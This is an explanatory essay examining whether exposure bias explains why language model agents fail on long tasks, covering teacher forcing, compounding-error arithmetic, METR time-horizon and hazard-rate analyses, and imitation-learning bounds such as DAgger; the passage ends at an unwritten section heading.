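# Does exposure bias explain why language model agents fail on long tasks?

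## What is exposure bias, and what must be true for it to explain agent failures?

Exposure bias is the loss in performance that occurs because a model was trained to continue sequences written by others but, in use, must continue its own. The term comes from research on text generation, where the sequences are sentences. Researchers now also apply it to language model agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task step by step by running commands, editing files or calling other software. These agents succeed less often on long tasks than on short ones, and exposure bias could explain why. An agent trained on good demonstrations makes a small mistake, which puts it in a situation that no demonstration covered. It acts worse there and makes more mistakes. It is hard to establish whether this is what happens, because several other processes produce the same observable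 pattern.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It takes everything in front of it, the prefix, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

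Training adjusts the model so that this product is high for real text. Suppose the text is "The ferry leaves at noon", but after "The ferry" the model gives most of its probability to "sank". Training penalises that prediction, then moves to the next position with the correct prefix, "The ferry leaves". Training a model to predict each token from the correct preceding tokens is called teacher forcing. When the model is used to generate text, its own output becomes part of the prefix, so if it writes "sank", it has to continue from "The ferry sank".

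Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that early mistakes can grow quickly because they may put the model in situations it never saw in training. At each token during training, their method randomly gave the model either the true previous token or its own guess, and it used the model's guesses more often as training went on. On image captioning, this raised BLEU-4, a score for overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Replacing the model's guesses with random tokens gave 29.2, so part of the gain came from noise of any kind. Training only on the model's guesses from the start gave 11.2. On a second task, parsing sentences, Bengio and colleagues said they could not tell whether the method reduced the mismatch between training and use or only reduced overfitting.

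The name arrived five months later, when Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called the discrepancy "exposure bias". They also spotted a flaw in the coin-flip method, which always takes its target from the reference sentence. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", training demands the word "walk" a second time. Their alternative began with teacher forcing and then gradually let the model write more of the sequence itself, with a reward for the finished text. Ranzato and colleagues used the term for the mismatch itself. Nobody doubts that the mismatch exists, though, and the later disputes are about what it costs, which is why it helps to keep the term for the loss. (Some 2026 work uses it for something else again: "procedural exposure bias", in Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026),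 *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents*, is a model's growing preference for an action the more often the supplied instructions mention it.)

### From words to actions

An agent is a language model run in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model receives a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. It replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the command, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. Each old prompt is therefore an exact prefix of the new one. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls. When the prompt nears the model's length limit, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

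After a few dozen steps, most of the prefix may consist of the agent's own actions and their consequences. At step t, the model chooses action a_t based on the state, which consists of the task x, the earlier actions a₁, …, a_{t−1} and the resulting observations o₁, …, o_{t−1} (notation from Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*). Developers often train agents by behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to predict the next action in recordings of an expert, either a person or a stronger model. This is teacher forcing applied to actions. It minimises the model's average error on expert states, which are the states the expert's actions lead to, but in use the model faces own states, which are the states its own actions lead to.

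In statistics, covariate shift is any difference between the states seen in training and those met in use. Exposure bias is a kind of covariate shift in which the learner's own actions cause the difference. An agent that meets a programming language missing from its training data also faces covariate shift, but it would do so even if it made no mistakes.

Unlike a wrong word in plain text generation, an agent's wrong action also changes something outside the text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the history, which is the text record the agent sees of what it did, from the world, which is the actual state of the files, databases or pages it acted on. The two can disagree. For example, if an agent deletes a file, removing that action from the history does not restore the file.

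### Where current training contains the mismatch

Much of the argument about exposure bias dates from a time when language models were trained almost entirely with teacher forcing. Training now also includes reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how a family of open models was trained. The largest model first learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then on another 1.9 trillion tokens that included recorded agent trajectories. Separate copies of the model were then trained with reinforcement learning in five domains, where they acted in an environment, a verifier scored the outcome, and training favoured whatever had succeeded. The team merged the copies and finished with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, to repair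 gaps such as unfamiliar formats of agent software. This fine-tuning, which again used teacher forcing, took 8.6 of the 13.3 days spent on this last part of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the reverse order, with supervised fine-tuning first and then three stages of reinforcement learning, one of them on long software tasks.

Developers often rely on imitation to train smaller models because it is cheaper. *Marathoner* (2026) had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks, kept only the runs that passed every test, and trained a model with 9 billion parameters to reproduce them.

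Li and colleagues sort the methods by whose states the model trains on and who supplies the target, and their scheme extends easily to pretraining:

| Stage | Who produced the prefix | What the model learns from | Mismatch with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | people and other models | the actual next token | yes |
| Imitation of expert trajectories | the expert | the expert's next action | yes |
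| Reinforcement learning | the model itself | a score for the outcome | no |
| On-policy distillation | the model itself | a stronger model's probabilities for each token | no |

Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation are both on-policy training, meaning training on situations that the model reached by its own actions. The "no" in the last column holds only for the kinds of task that the model practised, and at the lengths it practised. An agent that trained on attempts of a hundred steps and then works for a thousand will get into own states that it never reached in training. Still, exposure bias is a much more plausible explanation for the failures of a small model that only ever imitated Kimi K3 than for those of a model that spent weeks training on its own attempts, and evidence about the first model does not necessarily apply to the second.

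### Four claims

For text, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, broke the usual story into two parts: the mismatch in prefixes hurts performance, and the harm builds up as the text gets longer. An explanation of agent failures needs a little more. Four things have to be true:

1. Agents reach states that are absent from their training data.
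2. They act worse there because the states are unfamiliar.
3. The loss grows with the horizon, the number of steps a task needs.
4. Training on own states removes the loss.

The claim that agents reach states absent from the training data is trivial if taken literally, because any fifty-step prefix is almost certainly new, even one an expert produced on a new task. For exposure bias to explain failures, the states must be of a kind that the training data lack, and that difference must make the model worse. Even a marked difference need not prevent training from helping. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained a small model on a stronger model's actions, with the reasoning removed from every turn. In use, the small model wrote its own reasoning before each action, and that reasoning stayed in the history, so its prefixes looked unlike the training ones at every turn.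 Its success rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, still rose from 7% to 18%, though training with the reasoning left in raised it to 29%.

A failure rate that grows with the horizon, meaning the number of steps, is also weaker evidence for exposure bias than it looks. Compounding, in which small error rates per step lead to frequent failure over many steps, has several possible causes. One is that the chances of success at each step multiply, so failure becomes more likely over longer tasks even when the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, stays constant. (The "time horizon" published by the evaluator METR instead measures task length by how long skilled humans take.) Improvement after on-policy training is evidence for exposure bias only if the training changed only the states the model learned from. Reinforcement learning usually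 changes the learning signal as well, and may simply make the model better at the task.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, tested the claims one by one in a system much simpler than an agent. Their retriever searches for the passages needed to answer a question one at a time, and adds each passage it retrieves to the query for the next search. In training, the passages in the query were always correct. In use, on questions that need four passages, 19% of the queries contained a wrong passage at the second step, 70% at the third and 89% at the fourth. The retriever found a missing passage 67% of the time when the query contained no wrong passages, and 28% of the time when it did.

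That gap overstates the effect of the mistakes, because hard questions produce more mistakes and are still hard afterwards. So Qiu and colleagues deleted the wrong passages from contaminated queries and searched again. Success rose from 20.8% to 32.1%, which suggests that the mistakes themselves account for about 11 points of the gap and the difficulty of the questions for a good deal of it. The gap between clean and contaminated queries did not widen steadily with length. It was 38 points on two-passage questions, 27 on three-passage ones and 38 on four-passage ones. But the share of contaminated queries rose with each step, so a roughly constant drop in success from contamination can still produce a loss that grows with the horizon.

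Finally, they replaced half of the training states with states that the current retriever had itself reached, and kept the model, the loss and the rule for choosing wrong answers the same. The new retriever did about as well as the old one from clean queries, but after a mistake it recovered far more often, meaning it returned to a course that could still succeed. Planting wrong passages in otherwise correct training queries produced about half of the overall gain. This is about as strong as evidence for exposure bias gets, but the chains were four steps long and a wrong passage had no effect beyond remaining in the query.

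### The wrong file at step 12

Exposure bias is harder to identify in agents. Suppose a coding agent has to fix the way an online shop calculates sales tax. The repository contains two files called tax.py, one in use and one in a folder of old code that the program never loads. At step 12 the agent edits the old one, and at step 60 it stops with the bug still there. The log shows a mistake followed by a long decline, as we would expect from exposure bias, but at least four explanations fit it.

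The agent might have failed even if it had edited the right file, perhaps because the tax rule was too hard for it. We can test this by rerunning the task from step 12 with an expert's correct edit in place and checking whether the agent finishes. The agent could also have failed by chance, since even an agent with a constant error rate has many chances to make a mistake in the remaining 48 steps.

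Another possibility is that even an expert could not have repaired the damage. If the agent had also overwritten the shop's only table of tax rates, with no backup, an expert who took over at step 13 could not have recovered it. The agent's unfamiliarity with the situation would then not explain the failure. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the mistake at step 12 either, because the agent made it from an ordinary state, before anything had gone wrong.

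In the remaining two stories, the edit is harmless and one command would undo it. The agent may copy its mistake by opening and editing a second old file, because the prefix now shows work in the old folder and the model continues the pattern. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-conditioning, a rise in a model's error rate caused by seeing its own earlier errors in its context.

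Another possibility is that the state is unfamiliar. The agent does not repeat the mistake, but the tests keep failing after an edit that looks right. This never happened in the demonstrations, because the experts had opened the right file. The agent rewrites the tests, reinstalls packages and edits the configuration, when an expert would have checked which tax.py the program loads. Only this last explanation is exposure bias in the strict sense. Imitation leaves out recovery from the mistakes that this particular model tends to make. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) goes further, stating that under this kind of training "the model never learns to recover from failure". That seems too strong, because pretraining text includes plenty of people debugging their own mistakes, and a recorded run that passes all its tests may well contain a wrong turn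 and its repair.

Whether a model's copying of its own mistakes should also count as exposure bias is disputed. The argument for counting it is that teacher forcing on good demonstrations gives a model no practice in distrusting its own earlier steps, which on-policy training might provide. The argument against is that the model is in a fairly familiar state and is doing what it learned to do. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from next-token prediction itself, because much of training rewards the most likely continuation, and the most likely continuation of work full of errors is more errors.

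A frozen-state experiment can separate some of these explanations. The researcher stops the agent mid-task, changes only the history or only the world, and lets the agent continue. Restoring the overwritten table while leaving the log alone shows how much the damage mattered. Removing the wrong edit from the log helps whether the cause is copying or unfamiliarity. To separate those two, the researcher can give the agent an odd history that is free of mistakes, such as a correct route to the right file that no expert would have taken. If the agent still struggles, it has no mistake to copy, and unfamiliarity becomes the more likely cause.

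## Can small error rates alone explain failure on long tasks?

They can, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and a whole task of T steps with probability

success = p^T

Since p is below 1, this shrinks towards zero as T grows. To find the length at which success has fallen to some level s, set p^T equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

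T = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right falls to a 50% success rate after about 69 steps. With 99.9% of steps right, that takes about 693 steps. Higher success rates require much shorter tasks or far fewer errors. The 99% agent stays above 80% success for only 22 steps, and to finish a 69-step task 99% of the time, it would have to cut its errors to about one in 6,900 steps.

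Nothing in this calculation depends on how the agent learned to act. A model with no mismatch at all between training and use would show the same decline if it had the same p. In fact, exposure bias has hardly any room to act here. The first mistake ends the task, so it doesn't matter how badly the agent copes afterwards, and before that mistake the agent has only met states that correct actions lead to. (Some of those could still be states that no expert would have reached, so the room isn't quite zero.)

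### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same formula to argue that autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time, must fail on long answers. If each token has a probability e of making the answer incorrect, and later tokens can't correct it, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000.

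Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. Real models don't fit these assumptions well. Some tokens are nearly impossible to get wrong, one misunderstanding can cause a cluster of errors, and a coding agent that writes a faulty line can often run the program, read the error message and fix the line.

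Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, mainly attack the constant error rate. They divide the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on general knowledge, and the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely determine. Each group has its own error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

In the tax example, the choice between the two files is a key decision, but most of the tokens in the edit command are not. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that e_non approaches zero as context accumulates, so the chance of success depends almost entirely on k. If k grows with the square root of n, the chance of success falls more slowly than exponentially. If k stops growing at some point, additional length no longer lowers the chance of success.

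Arbuzov and colleagues' main evidence, a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, doesn't show that k grows this slowly. If the share stays at 9%, k grows in proportion to n and the decline is exponential again, only slower. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and no errors elsewhere, success would be 40% at 1,000 tokens and about 0.01% at 10,000. Slower growth of k is a hypothesis, and Arbuzov and colleagues say themselves that their predicted declines are not fitted curves. Taking a majority vote over several attempts would help in LeCun's model too, because random errors would lead to many different wrong answers while the right attempts agree. The 17.9-point gain in accuracy from voting on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, therefore doesn't rule out uniform errors, although Arbuzov and colleagues consider the two incompatible.

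### Letting the agent recover

The assumption that errors are unrecoverable does the most work, and it is easy to see what happens without it. Suppose an agent is either on course or off course. At each step, an agent that is on course makes an error with probability 0.01, and an agent that is off course gets back with probability 0.2. If b is the chance that the agent is off course now, the chance one step later is

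b_next = 0.8 × b + 0.01 × (1 − b)

The agent starts on course, so b starts at zero and rises until as many runs return to course at each step as leave it. That happens when 0.2 × b = 0.01 × (1 − b), which gives b = 0.01/0.21, or about 5%. After about twenty steps b is close to this level, and it stays there however long the task is. With the same 1% error rate but no recovery, more than half of the runs would be off course after 69 steps.

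Some errors are fatal, like overwriting the shop's only table of tax rates. If 5% of errors are fatal, the chance of a fatal error is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per step, and the success rate falls to half after ln(0.5)/ln(0.9995), or about 1,386 steps. (The half-life would be slightly longer if we accounted for the fact that an agent already off course can't go off course again.) So the same error rate can give a half-life of 69 steps or one twenty times as long, depending on what happens after an error.

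None of this needs exposure bias either, since an agent trained entirely on its own states could have the same two rates. But exposure bias could lower the recovery rate. An agent that had never practised recovering from the kinds of mistakes it makes might have a recovery rate of 0.01 instead of 0.2, and would end up off course half the time. In the extreme case, one command would undo any of its mistakes, but the agent never runs it. It then succeeds only if it never goes off course, which again has probability p^T, as if every mistake were irreversible. A good fit of p^T to real data therefore neither supports exposure bias nor rules it out.

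The number of mistakes is a little more informative. At a constant error rate, the expected number grows in proportion to the length of the task, whereas in imitation learning theory it can grow with the square of the length.

Miranda proposes fitting the formula without recovery and a two-state model with recovery to the success rates of systems that include a verifier. A verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, rejects invalid steps so that the language model can go back and try again. The post reports no result, and most of the evidence on the shape of the decline comes from elsewhere.

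### Success against task length

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an AI evaluator, measures the length of tasks that agents can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines the length of most tasks as the geometric mean of the professionals' successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon, a measure of difficulty, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions, so a two-hour task doesn't correspond to any particular number of steps.

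*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that models' horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Whatever limit LeCun's formula sets for a given model, that limit has risen with newer models. Either fewer mistakes or better recovery from them could produce this growth.

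Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's curves come from the simplest kind of failure process, a constant hazard rate for each minute that a human would need. This is p^T with T counted in human minutes instead of steps. Each agent then has a half-life, equal to its 50% horizon, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under this model, a rise in the horizon from one hour to 27 hours means that the chance of failing in any given hour's worth of work fell from 50% to about 2.5%.

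The hypothesis predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. The second inference seems too quick, because the agent in the two-state model also has a constant hazard rate after an initial period, even though it recovers from 95% of its errors, usually within a few steps.

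In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, which adds one parameter to the exponential curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, λ sets the overall scale, and κ determines whether the hazard is constant (κ = 1), rises with t (κ > 1) or falls (κ < 1). Every model had a κ below 1, mostly around 0.6, and humans had a κ of 0.37. At 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on about 20% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. It would also do worse than a constant hazard predicts on tasks shorter than two hours.

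The data don't settle exactly how success rates fall as tasks get longer. The logistic curve that METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull. The Weibull estimate of the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is one-twentieth of the logistic estimate. If agents' hazard rates fell as a task went on, that would be evidence against exposure bias as the main cause of failure, because exposure bias should make an agent more likely to fail once it has drifted into unfamiliar states.

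### Why a falling hazard may be an illusion

The curves compare different tasks, though. METR records whether an agent completes each task, and the fitted hazard rate comes from comparing success on, for example, ten-minute and ten-hour tasks rather than from when runs go wrong. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that such data cannot separate changes in the hazard within a task from differences between tasks. Demographers have known about this problem since the 1970s, and Ord had raised it in a footnote to the original half-life paper.

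The average hazard can fall as runs get longer even if no task becomes safer, because runs on hard tasks tend to fail earlier. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 1% per step, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 10%. At the first step, the average hazard is 5.5%. After twenty steps, 82% of the runs on easy tasks are still going, compared with 12% of the runs on hard tasks, so the average hazard among the remaining runs is 2.2%. After fifty steps, it is 1.1%.

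A mix of tasks can even hide a rising hazard. If the rates in the example climbed steadily over the first twenty steps, from 1% to 1.5% on easy tasks and from 10% to 15% on hard ones, the average would still fall from 5.5% to about 2.6%. A curve like METR's could therefore show a falling hazard even if exposure bias were making agents worse within every task.

METR's data suggest that tasks of similar length differ a great deal in how often an agent fails them. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had independently had a 50% chance of success, as p^T implies for tasks of equal length and difficulty, about 97% of the tasks would have shown mixed results over six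 attempts. Random errors that accumulate at the same rate on every task therefore describe these results poorly. Whether GPT-5 fails a two-hour task seems to depend largely on which task it is, even though its overall failure rate at that length is about 50%. The agent may still have had the skill for some of the tasks it always failed, since a task may lead it into the same early mistake on each attempt, and it may then fail to recover.

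Human time is also an odd unit for measuring an AI agent's risk of failure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. This means only that the 30-minute tasks in this collection are not much harder for AI than the 2-minute ones, but reading METR's curve as a survival curve would imply that agents run almost no risk of failure between the second minute and the thirtieth.

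The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raises the horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend over time looks reliable. The shape of an individual curve is less reliable, because random errors in the task lengths flatten it, and a flatter curve looks like a falling hazard.

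Repeated runs of the same task avoid part of this problem because its difficulty stays fixed, and a record of when each run went wrong would help more. Even then, the hazard rate would not identify a cause. A constant rate is consistent with independent slips that ruin the task, but also with frequent recovery and an occasional fatal error. Exposure bias predicts a rising rate, at least until most runs have reached unfamiliar states, but tasks that get harder towards the end would also produce one, and a growing context might too. A falling rate within a task might only mean that agents that misread the instructions fail early, while the others soon have working code and passing tests to build on.

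### Counting steps

A cleaner test varies the number of steps and keeps the kind of step the same. Mittal (2026) did this in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* with nine models and four artificial tasks whose answers a program could check. In three of the tasks, the model received a series of operations on account balances, a variable, or a string of letters, and reported the result. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes by calling a tool that revealed only the next node each time. The models were fairly old and ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3.

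Success fell with the number of steps, and p^T described the decline better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. We should expect roughly this result, because one wrong edit to the string makes every later version wrong, so the tasks largely satisfy p^T's assumption that errors are unrecoverable.

The agentic task fits the formula much less well. These are the success rates of the three strongest models by number of steps:

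| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |

If Qwen2.5-72B had a constant error rate, its 87% success rate at eight steps would imply 0.87 squared, or about 76%, at sixteen. Its actual success rate at sixteen was 13%. The rates appear to come from only fifteen runs each, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Either the later steps were harder or the agent got worse at them. Mittal also found that, in long runs across the study, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. In 21% of runs, and more often on longer tasks, the model at some point produced output that the software could not parse as an action. This may be one cause of the decline, and it has little to do with judgement.

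From a mean reliability of 0.61 per step, Mittal projects 42% success at eight steps and 24% at a hundred. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%, and to the hundredth it is practically zero. The projected figures would make sense if they were averages over many separate curves, with per-step reliability near 1 for some combinations of model and task and near 0 for others. Their slow decline would then be the same mixing effect as in METR's data, and no single agent would follow it.

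Mittal's comparison, designed to separate the number of steps from the length of the context, is the most useful one for exposure bias. On the three simpler tasks, when the operations arrived one per turn, each doubling of their number cut the odds of success by about 36%. The cut was 50% when the model could see only a shortened history with a carried-over summary of the state, so shortening the history did not help. When all the operations came in a single prompt, success was lower overall, but the cut per doubling was 33%, statistically indistinguishable from the first figure. In that condition the model had no earlier turns of its own to continue from, so continuing from them does not seem to be what made these models fail more often as the number of operations grew. Exposure bias remains possible within the answer, because the model may have written out intermediate results and relied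 on those.

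## Why can imitating an expert make errors grow faster than task length?

An imitator's mistakes can grow faster than in proportion to the length of the task, and roboticists worked out why long before language models could act as agents. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes an attempt to train a controller for a car in a racing game. Researchers recorded the screen and the steering while a person drove, and trained a simple linear predictor to predict the steering from the screen image. The controller failed three or four times a lap, often by driving off the road. The predictor matched the person's steering well on the recorded images, so it was not too simple. It did almost as well on recordings it had never seen, so it had not overfitted. No amount of extra data fixed the problem.

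The trouble was exposure bias. A small steering error took the car away from the middle of the road, where the person had kept it, so the screen showed views that were rare in the recordings. The predictor steered worse on those views, which took the car further out. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a learner errs with probability ε per step on expert states, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to εT².

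### The quadratic bound

Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every moment the car spends off the road, and suppose the expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner would choose a different action from the expert in the state the expert reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of ε_t over all T steps. Behaviour cloning trains the learner to make ε small, and a developer can estimate ε from demonstrations held back from training.

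Now let the learner and the expert start the same task and face the same random events. Until the learner first departs from what the expert does, the two are in the same state and pay the same cost. The chance that the learner has departed by step t is at most ε₁ + … + ε_t, which is at most Tε. After that it could be anywhere, and all we know is that it pays at most 1 more than the expert at each step. The expected extra cost at any single step is therefore at most Tε, and there are T steps:

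extra cost ≤ T × Tε = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner departs from the expert in at most 10% of runs, and the bound is 10 cost units out of a possible 100. If a wrong action cost one unit and had no further effect, the expected cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 40. At 1,000 steps, the bound reaches 1,000, the maximum possible cost, so it is uninformative.

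The bound is about twice as high as it needs to be if the learner errs at the same rate at every step. Its first mistake then comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and can spoil at most T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying these two quantities and summing over all t gives 4.9 units for ε = 0.001 and T = 100. The total is this low because the first mistake, if there is one, comes about halfway through on average, when only half of the task is left to spoil. The total still grows almost quadratically with T as long as Tε is small.

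Bagnell suggests reading T as an effective horizon rather than the number of decisions. The effective horizon depends on how long one mistake can keep causing trouble. If a car always returns to the middle of the road within twenty steps of an error, a thousand-step drive is no more dangerous per step than a hundred-step one.

### A wrong turn, with and without an exit

A task with three states can reach the full 10 units. The learner starts at a fork, where one branch leads to a good state and the other to a bad one. The expert always takes the good branch and stays in the good state. The learner takes the bad branch 10% of the time but never errs in the good state, so its average error rate on the expert's states over 100 steps is 0.1%, or ε = 0.001. The wrong turn and every step in the bad state each have a cost of 1. If the learner stays there until the end, its expected cost is 0.1 ×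 100 = 10.

Whether this is exposure bias depends on why the learner stays in the bad state. It is a pure case of exposure bias if the state has an exit that the expert would use immediately. The expert never enters the bad state, so no demonstration shows the exit, and a cloned learner may never use it. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives an example with no exit, in which both branches are permanent. The expert takes the good branch 90% of the time and the learner 85%, and this five-point difference lowers the learner's expected performance at every later step. An expert who took over in the bad state would be just as stuck, so the learner's unfamiliarity with it does no harm. Total error can therefore grow with the square of the task length without any exposure bias, and the proof does not depend on why the learner does badly after its first mistake.

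Ross and Bagnell's example assumes that the learner makes mistakes, without explaining why it would. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behaviour cloning would solve the example perfectly after a single demonstration, which is enough to show the right turn. They then construct harder tasks, with states so rare that the demonstrations are likely to miss some of them. In these tasks, every method that learns from N demonstrations has an expected loss of at least order |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of states and T is the task length. So quadratic growth can be a limit on learning itself, at least in environments built to be unforgiving.

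Teacher forcing can lead to the same growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a 2006 example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a model trained this way sees only the previous output in a sequence. In use, the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this comes to 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 when the model always sees the correct previous output. The formula applies to a sequence of yes-or-no answers in which each answer depends on the last, so one mistake makes all later answers wrong until another mistake makes them correct again.

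### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proposed what became the standard remedy. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, works as follows:

1. Train a learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner perform the task, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states. The learner's actions still determine what happens next.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, retrain the learner, and return to step 2.

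After a fixed number of rounds, the researcher keeps the version that does best in validation. The expert can also take some actions in early rounds, because a poor learner reaches states that a better one would never visit. In the experiments, though, letting the expert act only in the first round often worked best.

In the racing game, DAgger soon cut failures to almost none per lap, using the same number of expert examples as behaviour cloning. Cloning kept failing several times a lap however many examples it had. The two methods differed mainly in which states their examples covered, so this is good evidence that exposure bias caused the failures. However, the game is a favourable case for DAgger, because a driver who drifts towards the edge can usually steer back.

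The guarantee for DAgger depends on how much a mistake costs when someone competent deals with it. The recoverability term u is the largest increase in total cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε on its own states, then

extra cost ≤ uTε

To see why, imagine that the learner starts the task and hands over to the expert partway through. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the two disagree at that step, and then it adds at most u. The chance of disagreement averages ε over the T steps, so moving the handover from the start of the task, where the expert does everything, to the end, where the learner does, adds at most uTε. Ross and colleagues prove that at least one of DAgger's learners satisfies this bound up to a constant, given unlimited data in each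 round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. In their result, ε is the lowest error that any learner of the chosen type could achieve on the states collected.

At the fork with an exit, a wrong turn has a cost of 1 and the expert needs one more step to get out, so u = 2. A learner that still turns the wrong way 10% of the time, but has learned from the expert to use the exit, has an expected cost of 0.2 instead of 10. Without an exit, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again. DAgger loses its advantage because the expert has no useful advice in the bad state. The learner would still benefit from avoiding the wrong turn, but the expert's demonstrations already covered the fork.

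Rajaraman and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Even if a learner can question the expert during N attempts at the task, its worst-case error is at least of order |S|T²/N. Behaviour cloning already achieves that order with N demonstrations from a deterministic expert.

Even where recovery is possible, DAgger has another weakness. Its ε is the error rate on the states the learner itself reaches, where the right action may be harder to learn than on the expert's path. A small model might copy an expert's normal work well but be unable to copy the expert's debugging. Bagnell's version of the guarantee is that either DAgger finds a learner that makes about Tε mistakes, or the learning problem is too hard for an error rate of ε.

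u is also a worst-case measure, because it covers every action the learner could take, however unlikely. An agent that can run any command can delete its whole working folder, so u is close to its maximum for almost any coding task. The handover argument requires only the average harm of the wrong actions the learner actually takes. A researcher could estimate this average by sampling the learner's mistakes and letting an expert take over after each one.

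### Tasks that only succeed or fail

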